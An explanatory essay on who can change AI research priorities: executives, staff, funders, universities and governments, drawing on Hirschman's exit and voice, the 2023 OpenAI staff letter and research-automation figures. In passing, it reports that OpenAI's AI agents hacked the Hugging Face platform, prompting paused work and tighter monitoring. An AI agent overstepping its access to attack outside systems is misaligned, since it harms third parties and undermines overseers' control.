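# Who can change AI research practice, and when researchers should say what their field should do

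## Research practice, influence and voice: the ideas needed

Suppose a researcher at a company that trains large AI models thinks her field neglects a problem, such as how to tell whether a model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. She can stay silent, write a memo to her managers, publish an argument, sign an open letter or resign.

Companies, universities, funders and governments each decide part of what the AI research field does, with no central authority. The people inside them have very unequal power. An executive can start a hundred-person project, while a doctoral student usually controls little beyond her own next paper. This inequality raises the practical question of who can change what, and how, and the moral question of whether people with such influence owe anyone a statement of what they think the field should do. Discussing both questions requires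 a few terms.

Research practice means what a field studies, by which methods, at what pace, under which safeguards, and what it publishes. A research priority is a judgement that one line of work should get more people, money or computing power than another. For example, someone who says that twenty engineers should leave product work to study deception by AI models has stated a priority, while someone who only calls deception an important problem has not. Much of the argument in AI is about the split between capabilities research, which aims to make systems able to do more, and safety research, which aims to make them behave as intended and to limit the harm they can do. The argument is especially about the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. The two kinds of research overlap, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully may serve both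 aims.

### Five levers

A lever is a means of changing research practice. The most obvious is allocation, the power to direct money, staff or computing power. A research director uses it when giving a safety team a fifth of the company's chips. Another is a veto, the power to stop what others want to do. Axios' *AI makers get political* recounted that employees at Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed petitions in 2018 urging their companies to back away from contracts to supply AI software to defence and law enforcement agencies. The employees had no veto over those contracts and were appealing to executives who did.

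Admission is the choice of who gets to do the work. A professor who takes on six doctoral students in robot learning and none in software verification has influenced both subjects for years, perhaps without thinking of it as influence. Rule-setting affects more people, because a rule binds people its makers never meet. In October 2025 arXiv, the website where AI researchers commonly post papers ahead of formal publication, changed its practice for computer science. *Attention Authors* (2025), the notice of the change, requires review articles and position papers to pass peer review at a journal or conference before they are submitted to the site. 404 Media reported that the reason was a flood of low-effort, AI-generated papers. As a side effect, a researcher who wants to post an argument about priorities there now needs reviewers to approve it first.

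The last lever is persuasion. For example, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier labs signed a letter asking the US government to help develop ways of pacing AI development. With persuasion, unlike the other four levers, somebody else must still decide. We can test whether a person holds one of those four by asking what would change if she acted and convinced nobody.

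Fame by itself only helps someone persuade people. A celebrated physicist who warns about AI on television allocates no research money, while a programme officer whom nobody outside the field has heard of may decide which of forty proposals a funding agency supports. Some people have both fame and the power to make such decisions. When a lab's chief scientist signs an open letter, for example, they add a public argument to the powers that come with the job. Anyone who makes a claim about what "influential" researchers owe others has to specify which kind of influence they mean.

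### Voice and exit

The usual terms for what dissatisfied people do, exit and voice, come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970). His later dictionary essay, *Exit and voice* (2008), defines exit as withdrawal from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as the attempt to improve it through communication. In research, exit covers leaving an employer or a line of work, with or without giving reasons. Voice covers any attempt to change an organisation or a field by stating a view to it or about it. The memo in the opening case is internal voice, which only colleagues and managers hear.

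Hirschman thought that the possibility of exit could help voice or ruin it. A manager who knows that a good researcher could join a rival next month has a reason to listen to her. But when leaving is so easy that nobody bothers to complain, voice is lost. In one of his examples, the Nigerian railway, the customers who cared most about good service moved their goods to trucks, so the railway lost the people who would have complained loudest. The same can happen in a lab if its most valuable members leave first. Those are likely to be the researchers with the strongest outside offers, whose objections carried the most weight. A researcher's threat to leave has force only while she stays, and each departure leaves fewer people to support the next internal objection. Hirschman argued from illustrations, among them railways, schools and migration, which make both effects believable but don't show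 which is stronger in a research lab.

People can also combine exit and voice in one act. Hirschman noticed that people who withdraw spectacularly are closer to voice than emigrants who leave quietly and stop caring about the place they left. Resigning publicly and giving reasons is a spectacular withdrawal in this sense. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic this way in September 2026, and according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), colleagues remarked that he had made public what they had been telling one another in a group chat.

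His distinction between private and public goods also applies to AI. A customer who abandons a bad railway no longer suffers its delays, but a researcher who leaves a lab because she thinks its work endangers everyone is still exposed to what the lab does. Leaving silently may therefore ease her conscience without addressing her complaint.

### Opinions, results, testimony, disclosures and lobbying

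A research result is a claim about what is true, together with a method others can use to check it. An opinion on priorities, or what people should do next, usually rests on results but also requires a forecast of what different lines of work would produce and a judgement of how valuable that would be. Two researchers can accept every published measurement of how often models deceive their users and still disagree about whether ten people or a thousand should work on the problem.

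Two of the field's largest conferences make this distinction in their procedures. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) invites position papers, which argue for a view about what should be done, and contrasts them with its other papers, which generally report advances already made. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) defines position papers in nearly the same way and gives reviewers separate criteria for them.

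Expert testimony differs from an opinion on priorities mainly in who starts the exchange. A court, legislature or agency asks a question, and the specialist answers within her expertise. The question may well be about priorities ("should the government fund more of this?"). Her testimony then contains an opinion, but the audience asked for it and can cross-examine her on it.

Scholars most often define whistleblowing as Near and Miceli did in *Organizational Dissidence* (1985): a current or former member of an organisation discloses illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the employer's control to someone who may be able to act. Near and Miceli took "illegitimate" from the sociologist Max Weber, to mean outside the authority that members and society accept the organisation as having. A company normally has the authority to move money from safety research to product work. Staff who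 object to such a move are suggesting improvements, which Near and Miceli counted as another form of dissidence. An employee who reveals that the company told a regulator it ran tests it never ran is blowing the whistle, because the company had no authority to do that.

Under this definition, whether a practice is illegitimate depends on who judges it, a weakness Near and Miceli partly conceded. A researcher who thinks the whole race to build stronger models is immoral could describe any criticism of her employer as whistleblowing. Whistleblowing differs from criticism mainly because it requires "disclosure". The researcher must tell her audience a fact about the company's conduct that it didn't already have, and if everything she cites was already public, she has given an opinion, however serious. Near and Miceli also held that a whistleblower lacks the authority to stop the practice she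 reports. By their account, an executive who controls the budget and thinks it is wrongly divided can't be a whistleblower about it, though she can change the budget or argue with whoever prevents her.

Under the US *Lobbying Disclosure Act*, whether someone is lobbying depends more on the channel and the client than on what the speaker believes. The Act defines a lobbying contact as a communication to certain federal officials, on behalf of a client, about matters such as legislation, regulations, government programmes or nominations. Congress exempted publicly available articles and speeches, testimony before its own committees, and disclosures protected by whistleblower law. A lab researcher who visits a senator's office to argue for the bill her employer wants is therefore making a lobbying contact, but she could make the same argument in a published essay without making one. One visit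 would not make her a lobbyist, because the Act defines lobbyists as people who make more than one contact for pay and spend at least a fifth of their working time for that client, over three months, on lobbying. Readers can't judge from these rules whether the essay is sincere, and an employee may publish her own view while holding shares in the company that would gain from it.

### Three hard cases

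A reviewer who recommends rejecting a conference paper because she has found an error in the proof is judging a result. If she recommends rejection because she thinks the whole topic is a waste of effort, she is enforcing a research priority, and the authors may never find out. The NeurIPS criteria of novelty, rigour and significance leave room for both reasons, because significance is partly a judgement about what the field needs. Her recommendation influences the decision, though other reviewers and the conference chairs limit that influence. She exercises hardly any voice, because she keeps her opinion of the topic private or disguises it as a remark about quality. If she wrote "the experiments are sound, but I do not think this problem deserves attention", she would be making the same recommendation but stating an opinion that others could answer.

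When a senior researcher switches subjects without comment, she exits a line of work and reallocates her own time and perhaps her students'. Her choice is some evidence of what she thinks worthwhile, but onlookers who read it as a verdict on the old subject would be guessing, since she may have lost a grant, grown bored or followed a friend. Because she gave no reason, those who still work on the old subject have no argument to rebut.

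Conferences define position papers as opinions, but some largely make factual claims. Among the sample titles that NeurIPS (2026) offered to prospective authors, "Virtual cell models must predict more than gene expression" is advice on what to work towards, while "Deployment of agentic AI is hurting society" is largely a factual claim about the effects of AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. ICML's *2026 position papers* (2026) include one in which Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani argue, against a report by the evaluation group METR, that the data do not support exponential growth in AI capabilities. That dispute is about how to fit a curve, and further measurement can count for or against either side. A sensible reader would check the factual premises of such papers like any other result, and ask separately whether the recommendation follows from them.

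### An old question in AI

AI researchers have argued for decades about what they should speak up on. Barbara Grosz of Harvard traced the concern back at least to the 1970s, when Charles Rosen and Nils Nilsson at the research institute SRI said the field needed to think about workers whom industrial automation would displace. Grosz made the point in Eaton, Dietterich and colleagues (2015), *Who Speaks for AI?*, a set of replies that followed a panel at that year's International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). Well-known scientists from other fields had been warning that AI might threaten humanity's existence, and about 3,000 AI and robotics researchers had signed an open letter on autonomous weapons. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, who chaired the panel, did not share the fear of imminent catastrophe. He complained that the professional societies' silence "has been deafening"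 and that the people who knew what AI could do were absent from the debate.

Some of the panellists wanted AI organisations to issue press releases and speak on policy. Others thought that nobody could speak for the whole community and that individuals should debate in their own names. A third view was that the field should present facts and not opinions.

The written replies show little conflict over whether individual researchers should speak publicly. Grosz held that AI scientists each have a responsibility to speak on matters within their expertise, without exaggerating benefits or risks. The disagreement was over whether professional societies should take positions. Grosz thought it irresponsible to present an opinion as a society's when only some members hold it, and asked how many members must dissent before the opinion stops being the society's. Stuart Russell of Berkeley answered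 that a democratic process for forming policy could ease that problem, and pointed to existing positions such as the American Physical Society's on nuclear testing. Peter Stone of the University of Texas suggested surveying members and publishing minority opinions.

Russell's larger claim was that a society does not escape blame by staying neutral, because "inaction is a form of action" and those who choose it are responsible for its predictable consequences. Since this covers only predictable consequences, a society whose statement would change nothing has little to answer for. The argument therefore needs evidence that speaking would have had an effect.

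There were two further challenges to the facts-only view. Maria Gini of the University of Minnesota gave the example of a driverless car that must either hit another car or swerve into a pole. Somebody has to decide how the software weighs the lives at stake, and Gini thought that society at large should do so, with researchers opening the discussion. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, by contrast, wanted professional societies to facilitate debate and mostly refrain from taking positions. Yet as programme chair of the 2016 conference, he explained that the organisers had chosen "Human-Aware AI" as its theme to highlight the benefits of AI when the press was preoccupied with its dangers. Choosing a theme involves judging what deserves attention, though Kambhampati did publish his reasons.

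Three years later Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist and former adviser to President Obama, took a similar question to a much larger audience at NeurIPS in Montreal. He told the researchers that they had a duty to be more active and constructive in public life, because people whose lives AI will change deserve some say in how it changes them. In his slides, *Machine Learning Meets Public Policy* (Felten, 2018), he set aside two familiar roles for the expert. One is to dictate the decision, to which he replied, "Who elected you?" The other is to supply "just the facts".

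Felten used a small voting model to explain why facts are not enough. In it, three voters each score two bills, and a positive score means support. Each voter's score for a package of both bills is the sum of their two scores.

| Voter | Bill 1 | Bill 2 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Bob | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Charlie | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each bill passes alone by two votes to one, but the package fails by the same margin. A legislator who follows the majority of these constituents will support each bill and oppose the pair. This looks like a failure of logic to a scientist, but a lecture on the merits of the bills would not resolve it. Felten instead proposed that experts learn what officials already know and want, then lay out the available choices in those terms, over repeated meetings that build trust.

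It is a toy model, and Felten was talking more about public policy than about the field's own priorities, though the two overlap wherever governments fund research. The Royal Society's *Close encounters* (2018), a summary of the talk, lists his practical requests: two-way dialogue with policymakers, researchers in government posts, and careers that reward such work. The first two depend on the third. In Packt Hub's account, Felten warned that very few people will do policy work if they have to sacrifice their careers to do it.

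## Influence inside AI companies: executives, research leads and staff

Executives hold most of the formal power over research inside a frontier lab. Researchers influence that research by proposing experiments, bringing evidence to their managers and, occasionally, threatening to leave.

### Who decides what

Whoever allocates a lab's computing power settles many research priorities at once, because almost every experiment on a large model needs it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models, makes the chief executive or a delegate responsible for resourcing safeguards, according to a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Outsiders rarely see how a lab divides its computing power, but Anthropic gave a partial view in September 2026 with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.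 Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that in one sample week that July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. A researcher who thinks that share is too small can now cite the figure. It is weak evidence on its own, because one week may be unusual and a safety team that studies small models can employ many people while using few chips.

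Researchers have more influence over headcount. A director approves new posts, but existing staff can ask to change subject, and those who interview candidates influence who is hired. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reported that documented work on safety and alignment grew 77% between January and September. Some of the growth came from new hires and some from researchers who moved from other work. Growth sped up after July, when OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

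It is harder to establish who may start or stop a large training run. An earlier OpenAI report from September, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), says that people still set the company's research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems, but "people" could mean the chief executive or an engineer. After the Hugging Face incident, the company paused some reinforcement-learning work, in which a model learns from rewards, while it strengthened security and monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

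A researcher who sees something wrong in a run can report it and recommend a pause. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that this is different from having the power to stop the run, and calls on every lab to say publicly who has that power and whether a decision to stop would hold if competitors carried on. Its model is the rocket launch, where a "no-go" from any station holds the countdown, and a researcher with the same right could veto a run.

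At OpenAI the chief executive or a delegate also makes the final decision on release, after an internal Safety Advisory Group gives its recommendations, and may accept any remaining risk. A researcher therefore has the best chance to affect the decision earlier, through the tests whose results reach that group. She can influence what the tests look for, how hard the testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and how plainly the write-up describes a bad result.

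### Publication review

Labs also decide what their researchers may publish. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a former OpenAI employee, who requested anonymity for fear of professional retaliation, described the company's review as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff. The employee said these staff searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than rigour.

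Review affects research long before anyone submits a paper. Suppose a researcher can spend six months on either of two equally interesting projects. The first is sure to pass review. The second, on how the company's own model misleads users, has an even chance of being blocked, so it offers half the expected publications for the same effort. If she cares about publishing, she will pick the first. The former employee said that people who expected a refusal wondered why they should put in the time. Counting blocked papers would understate the effect of review, because it leaves out the projects that researchers never start.

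A former researcher told Transformer that OpenAI set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. If so, anyone who treats the company's publications as a fair sample of its staff's findings will be too optimistic.

At least some researchers had more freedom in the past. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, recalled being relatively well insulated from commercial pressure, with room for research that had no obvious product use. Transformer dates the tighter control at OpenAI and DeepMind to around 2022, while Hilton was still at OpenAI, so the insulation probably varied by team.

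This evidence is thin because it comes from a few people's recollections of one company, and a lab can have good reasons to hold back a paper, such as keeping a method from competitors. OpenAI does publish some awkward material. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), the company's November report included one researcher who had no confidence that humans would keep their advantage in generating ideas for long, and others who complained of low-quality output from the agents. A researcher drawn to a sensitive topic could ask for a commitment to publish before she starts, so that she can still choose another project if the lab refuses.

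### Why executives listen

Researchers have few formal powers, and their influence is usually explained by their scarcity. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, published in early 2025, a venture capitalist who invests in AI repeated an accomplished technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The essay's author acknowledged that the number had grown. Pay is better evidence of scarcity than an anonymous estimate, because companies don't pay huge sums for people they can easily replace. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported that competition for staff in 2025 had pushed packages for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars.

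Employers have more to lose from a threat to leave when skilled staff are scarce. But a departure doesn't always change what the company does, because someone else usually takes the job, often with similar ideas, as the Brookings essay concedes.

Researchers also work more closely with the models than executives do, so they are more likely to know which fix would help and which would backfire. A manager who overrules them has to find another expert or guess. This advantage is smaller when the executive is also a strong researcher, and greatest for whoever ran the relevant experiment.

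Curi gives several examples of this influence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, scrapped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers, and it later backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. OpenAI's spokesperson attributed the shift to the rapid advance of the company's own technology, and Curi's sources said executives were also responding to a political backlash. Staff pressure was probably one cause among several. All of these examples concern lobbying and donations, and a company can change its position on a bill without reallocating chips between projects. Staff influence also has limits. OpenAI dismissed three employees that October for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

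Petitions that don't threaten the company with a loss have succeeded less often. In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, the journalist Garrison Lovely describes two letters from early 2026. In one, nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 from OpenAI opposed the Pentagon's use of their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. In the other, over 600 Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse classified work. Google and OpenAI both made deals that allow "any lawful use" in classified settings. Google DeepMind's UK employees then voted to unionise, the first such vote at a frontier AI company.

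A union or a looser staff organisation could turn scattered objections into a threat that management has to take into account. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a blog post from November 2026, argues that a dozen leading researchers could force a negotiation by threatening to walk out, regardless of labour law. In one of its examples, executives order staff to build a model with a design that is harder to monitor, and justify the order by pointing to a rival. Organised staff at both companies could refuse together. That would answer the usual excuse that a competitor will do it anyway, though only for the two companies involved. The post concedes that such a pact might be borderline legal. It also suggests more modest demands, such as disclosure of how a company divides its computing power, or a deadline for bringing in independent evaluators.

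### The OpenAI letter of November 2023

The best-known test of staff power came at OpenAI in November 2023. On Friday 17 November, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. By that evening, Greg Brockman, three senior researchers and dozens of other staff had resigned, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI. On Monday 20 November, employees published a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reported that about 500 people signed at the outset, including several executives. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

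The signatories' threat to leave OpenAI was credible mainly because they had little to lose. The letter, as quoted in SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis. Here's what you need to know*, said that Microsoft had assured positions for all OpenAI employees at a new subsidiary. They could therefore expect to keep their salaries and colleagues, which someone who resigns alone gives up. The Friday resignations had already shown that some would go. And because nearly everyone signed, the directors could not hope to carry on with the 23 who would have stayed.

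The board still refused on the Monday night, but it gave way within days and Altman returned as chief executive, as Hetzner (2023) reported in Fortune. The letter was not the only reason. OpenAI's investors were also working to bring Altman back, and Microsoft, which owned 49% of the company's for-profit subsidiary, had signalled that it would not object, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. The staff's threat had force because Microsoft had offered them jobs. The episode shows that staff could make a board's decision unworkable when senior managers and the main investor were on their side, but it doesn't show what staff could have done alone.

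The 2023 staff letter is even weaker evidence that staff can change research priorities. Everyone who signed wanted the same simple thing, the return of one man. A dispute over priorities would divide them, since moving a fifth of the chips to safety research, for example, would give some teams more and others less. Several executives signed this letter, but they would not sign one against their own research plan. A rival company might not offer 700 people jobs to do slower or more cautious work. A walkout over a training run or safety budget that management did not want to change would be a closer test.

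### Principles without authority

Staff who worked on making AI products responsible had a much weaker position in the years before that letter. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations in late 2019. The practitioners worked in law, policy, engineering, product management and other functions, and 21 of them were in the United States. One survey of the field had by then counted 84 published sets of principles, but the practitioners had no settled place in their organisations' decisions. Eleven of the 26 did the work as volunteers outside their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone.

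The interviewees said their organisations most often acted only under outside pressure, above all the prospect of disastrous press coverage. Some learned to use this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, the investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. One interviewee sent screenshots of bad results to key colleagues to win their support. In several organisations, managers created a full-time team only after volunteers, sometimes risking their careers, had investigated possible bias in models that were due to be deployed. Participants in a follow-up workshop helped shape the study's recommendations, which included giving people at several levels of an organisation a veto.

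Ali, Smart and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, studied technology workers responsible for bringing ethics into product development and found a similar gap between policies, practices and outcomes. These workers struggled to get ethics prioritised in companies built around product launches, and ethical improvements were hard to express in the metrics that managers rewarded. As a result, workers who raised problems bore much of the risk themselves, especially those from marginalised backgrounds.

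Both studies describe an earlier industry, and neither can be used to estimate a percentage for frontier labs today. Rakova and colleagues found participants through personal recommendations and excluded people whose roles were purely research. Their interviewees are still a useful comparison because they had a mandate, at least on paper, and sometimes a job title, but a company could launch its product without them. A leading model-builder may have no formal say over safety and still be listened to, because the company can't easily train its next model if she leaves. If AI systems learn to do her work, she could be in much the same position as the responsible-AI staff of 2019.

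### Automation and bargaining power

AI systems already do a large part of the labs' research work. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explained that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area measured. In October, agents at OpenAI completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models. OpenAI cautioned that some of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers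 hand over.

Lovely concludes that researchers who succeed in automating their work will lose their leverage before anybody else does. Astral Codex Ten warns that AI systems which improve their successors could start to make these employees obsolete as soon as 2027. A strike hurts a company because work stops, so it would hurt less if agents kept running and a few loyal colleagues could supervise them. In a survey, OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The question was hypothetical, and the respondents were not about to lose any colleagues, but the answer suggests that they already rely heavily on agents and that some of them could be replaced.

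Automation also removes a quieter way for employees to resist. According to the Brookings essay, building anything new takes many people, so a few committed employees could influence a project they thought dangerous. When agents write the code and launch the experiments, fewer people have to agree to work on the project.

The opposing argument is that automation makes people more valuable if they can do the tasks that agents can't. If a lab automates nine tasks out of ten, the tenth limits the pace of all its work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* identifies the remaining human advantage as research taste, the judgement of which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. If people keep that role, each of them will steer far more work than before, and a single resignation could do the company more harm. OpenAI's records support this argument for now. Its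 researchers credited people with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and agents rarely did high-level planning.

Workers may also gain while an employer still needs them to teach an AI system to do their jobs. *Training Your Replacement* (Gans and Landry, 2026) starts from a standard economic model in which an employer pays a worker more than she could earn elsewhere, so that she fears dismissal and works hard. A worker training an AI system to do her job will lose that job anyway once the training is complete, so she fears dismissal less and the employer has to pay her a larger premium. She can also obstruct the training, for example by withholding context when she diagnoses a problem. Gans and Landry cite Meta, which began recording employees' keystrokes and screens as training data in April 2026. More than 1,600 employees signed a petition against the programme,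 and by June Meta had scaled it back.

An experiment on 971 people from an online survey platform gives some support to the idea that workers hold back. Half of them watched a video explaining that records of workers' behaviour, including the participants' own survey answers, can train AI. In that group, 41% refused to share their past answers for a $10 bonus, compared with 25% of those who saw a video without that message, according to iAfrica's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*. But refusing to sell survey answers is very different from obstructing a research programme. Lab researchers who run agents all day produce code, logs and corrections as they go, and one person holding back would hardly be noticeable among thousands of such records. In Gans and Landry's model, a company can also remove the worker's extra gain by promising a large enough bonus on completion. That gain is only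 in pay, which may not give a researcher any more say over priorities.

Much therefore depends on whether research taste continues to come from people. Anthropic tested one part of it on 129 moments from real sessions where a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. Its best model in November 2025 proposed a better next step than the researcher in 51% of cases, and a newer model did so in 64% by April 2026. These figures don't show that the models have better judgement overall, because Anthropic chose moments where the human choice had room for improvement, but the trend is upward. OpenAI also shows signs of change. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out two months after GPT-6 Astra, researchers who worked on the first stage of training described developing ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Those who worked on later training and on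 safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people.

On this evidence, automation has probably begun to reduce the influence of staff who mainly carry out other people's plans, while the few who choose the direction of research are at least as hard to replace as before. A board would then have less to fear from a repeat of the 2023 letter, since 700 signatures would matter less if fifty people and their agents could keep the research going. Those fifty could organise more easily than the 700 did, but the company could also more easily pay them to stay, or pick people who already agree with its plans.

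Formal authority could preserve some of employees' influence as their skills become less scarce. Anthropic is considering requiring people to review and approve certain decisions as agents take on more of its research, but it had not said which decisions when *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) appeared in November. That paper proposes that labs disclose which decisions they reserve for people and how they ensure that the people approving them can form their own judgement. An employee who reads only the agents' summary of a training run before approving it has the formal power to veto the run, but she may not know when to use that power.

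## Influence from outside: funders, academics, conferences, evaluators and governments

People outside the frontier labs can fund research elsewhere, choose which students to admit and which papers to accept, write rules, argue with decision-makers and, if a lab lets them in, inspect its work. They can't give a lab's safety team more chips or halt its training runs. Their influence depends partly on how much AI research still happens outside companies.

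### What universities still control

Academics write most of the field's papers, while companies build nearly all of its leading models, according to *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI). It counts notable models using a list from the research group Epoch AI, which picks them by hand for technical advances, historical importance or citations. The figures on PhDs below are from Stanford HAI's *Education* (2026), and those on computing capacity are from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers*.

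| Measure | Industry | Academia |
|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 87 of 95 | 1 of 95 |
| Global AI computing capacity, 2025 | 80% | under 20%, including governments |
| New AI PhDs in the US and Canada, 2024 | 63% | 32% |
| AI publications, 2024 | 11.5% | 68.1% |

Epoch AI found that companies held only 40% of computing capacity as recently as 2019. Their share has since grown, which limits the questions academics can study. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs, the chips that train AI models, at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. With four GPUs, a doctoral student can train a small model to deceive its users and test ways to detect the deception. To learn whether her method works on a model as large as those the labs deploy, she needs a lab's cooperation.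 Even if she finds the chips, she can't simply rebuild the large model, because developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025.

Money would close some of this gap. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, and several of them rent it to anyone who can pay. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to users other than the frontier labs.

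Companies' share of the 100 most-cited AI papers fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. But citation counts leave out methods that labs keep secret, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts such as the size of their largest models. The drop therefore doesn't prove that academics are regaining control of the field.

Choosing which PhD students to admit may be the strongest way universities can still influence AI research practice. Most new AI PhDs in the US and Canada take jobs in industry, so a professor who trains her students to detect deception by models also influences the skills of some companies' staff. The number of new AI PhDs there rose 22% between 2022 and 2024, and Stanford HAI reports that all of the growth went to academia. Graduates may have come to prefer universities, or companies may have had fewer openings for beginners.

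### Who pays for research

The US government spent about $20.4 billion on AI-related contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026). The United Kingdom, the largest public spender in Europe, spent $1.6 billion over the same period. Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 alone, fourteen times the US government's twelve-year total. This comparison exaggerates the gap between private and public research funding, because private investors also pay for products, salespeople and data centres.

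Public money is also a small part of safety research funding, where the big funders outside the labs are philanthropists. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving said it had committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reported that Coefficient Giving also helped to start, and still funds, Redwood Research, a safety organisation that OpenAI called in after its agents hacked Hugging Face.

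Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen philanthropic funders. Their expected giving for 2026 totals roughly $1.9 billion, though this counts some money twice because funders also give through one another. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the total. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is next with $250 million. By 1 November, the foundation had not published a list of the AI grants it said it was finalising in June. The labs' internal spending is hard to compare with these sums, since Anthropic's figure of about 6% for safety is a share of computing power rather than an amount of money.

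A public fund for the same kind of work is much smaller. The UK's AI Security Institute created the Alignment Project, which pools money from governments, charities and companies and pays up to £1 million per project. The fund's first round split about £27 million among some 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Coefficient Giving committed roughly ten times as much, $352 million, in August 2026 alone.

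Grantmakers therefore allocate resources almost as directly as a lab's executives do, and few people are involved. Coefficient Giving has 43 staff on teams that focus on AI. It finds most of its grants through its own research, and several other large funders likewise ignore or discourage unsolicited proposals. One of its grantmakers explained in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the team had closed an open call for proposals so that it could look for people to fill gaps that no good applicant had addressed. When a funder works this way, its staff decide what work the field lacks and then recruit someone to do it, so a researcher who disagrees with their choices has no rejected proposal to appeal.

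Other funders divide the decision among more people. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose founding donor is Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, relied on twelve part-time recommenders in 2026. It had expected one of the round's three themed tracks to receive $2 million to $4 million, but the recommenders gave that track $31 million. The fund can still overrule them. In October it withdrew its support for one researcher because of public statements it found objectionable, so its funding decisions can also affect what grantees feel free to say.

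Funders can also have interests of their own. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money (£5.6 million) and described its grant as support for independent work outside the labs. The project's advisers include a Google DeepMind scientist and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Pooling the money makes it harder for one donor to steer a grant, but companies are still involved in a fund that pays for research into their products. The Astralis Foundation, another funder on Manifund's list, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in AI companies itself, and by default gives the shares to a malaria charity so that it doesn't profit from policies it pays others to develop.

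None of these funders can make a lab use the results. If a grantee finds a better way to monitor AI agents, somebody inside a company still has to decide to install it.

### How a grant call changes a proposal

A grant call can change what academics study before the funder has rejected any applications. For *A Study of Industry Influence in the Field of AI Research* (2024), Berman, Williams and Cohen interviewed 90 academics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia between May 2022 and March 2023. All belonged to university research networks that used "AI" to describe themselves.

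The interviewees said that national funders wanted research with "impact", which in practice meant applied work with partners outside the university. Universities could tie promotion to how well a researcher arranged such partnerships. An academic on an insecure contract therefore needed a partner, often a company, and a topic that the partner cared about, so the company could influence her research without asking her to change it.

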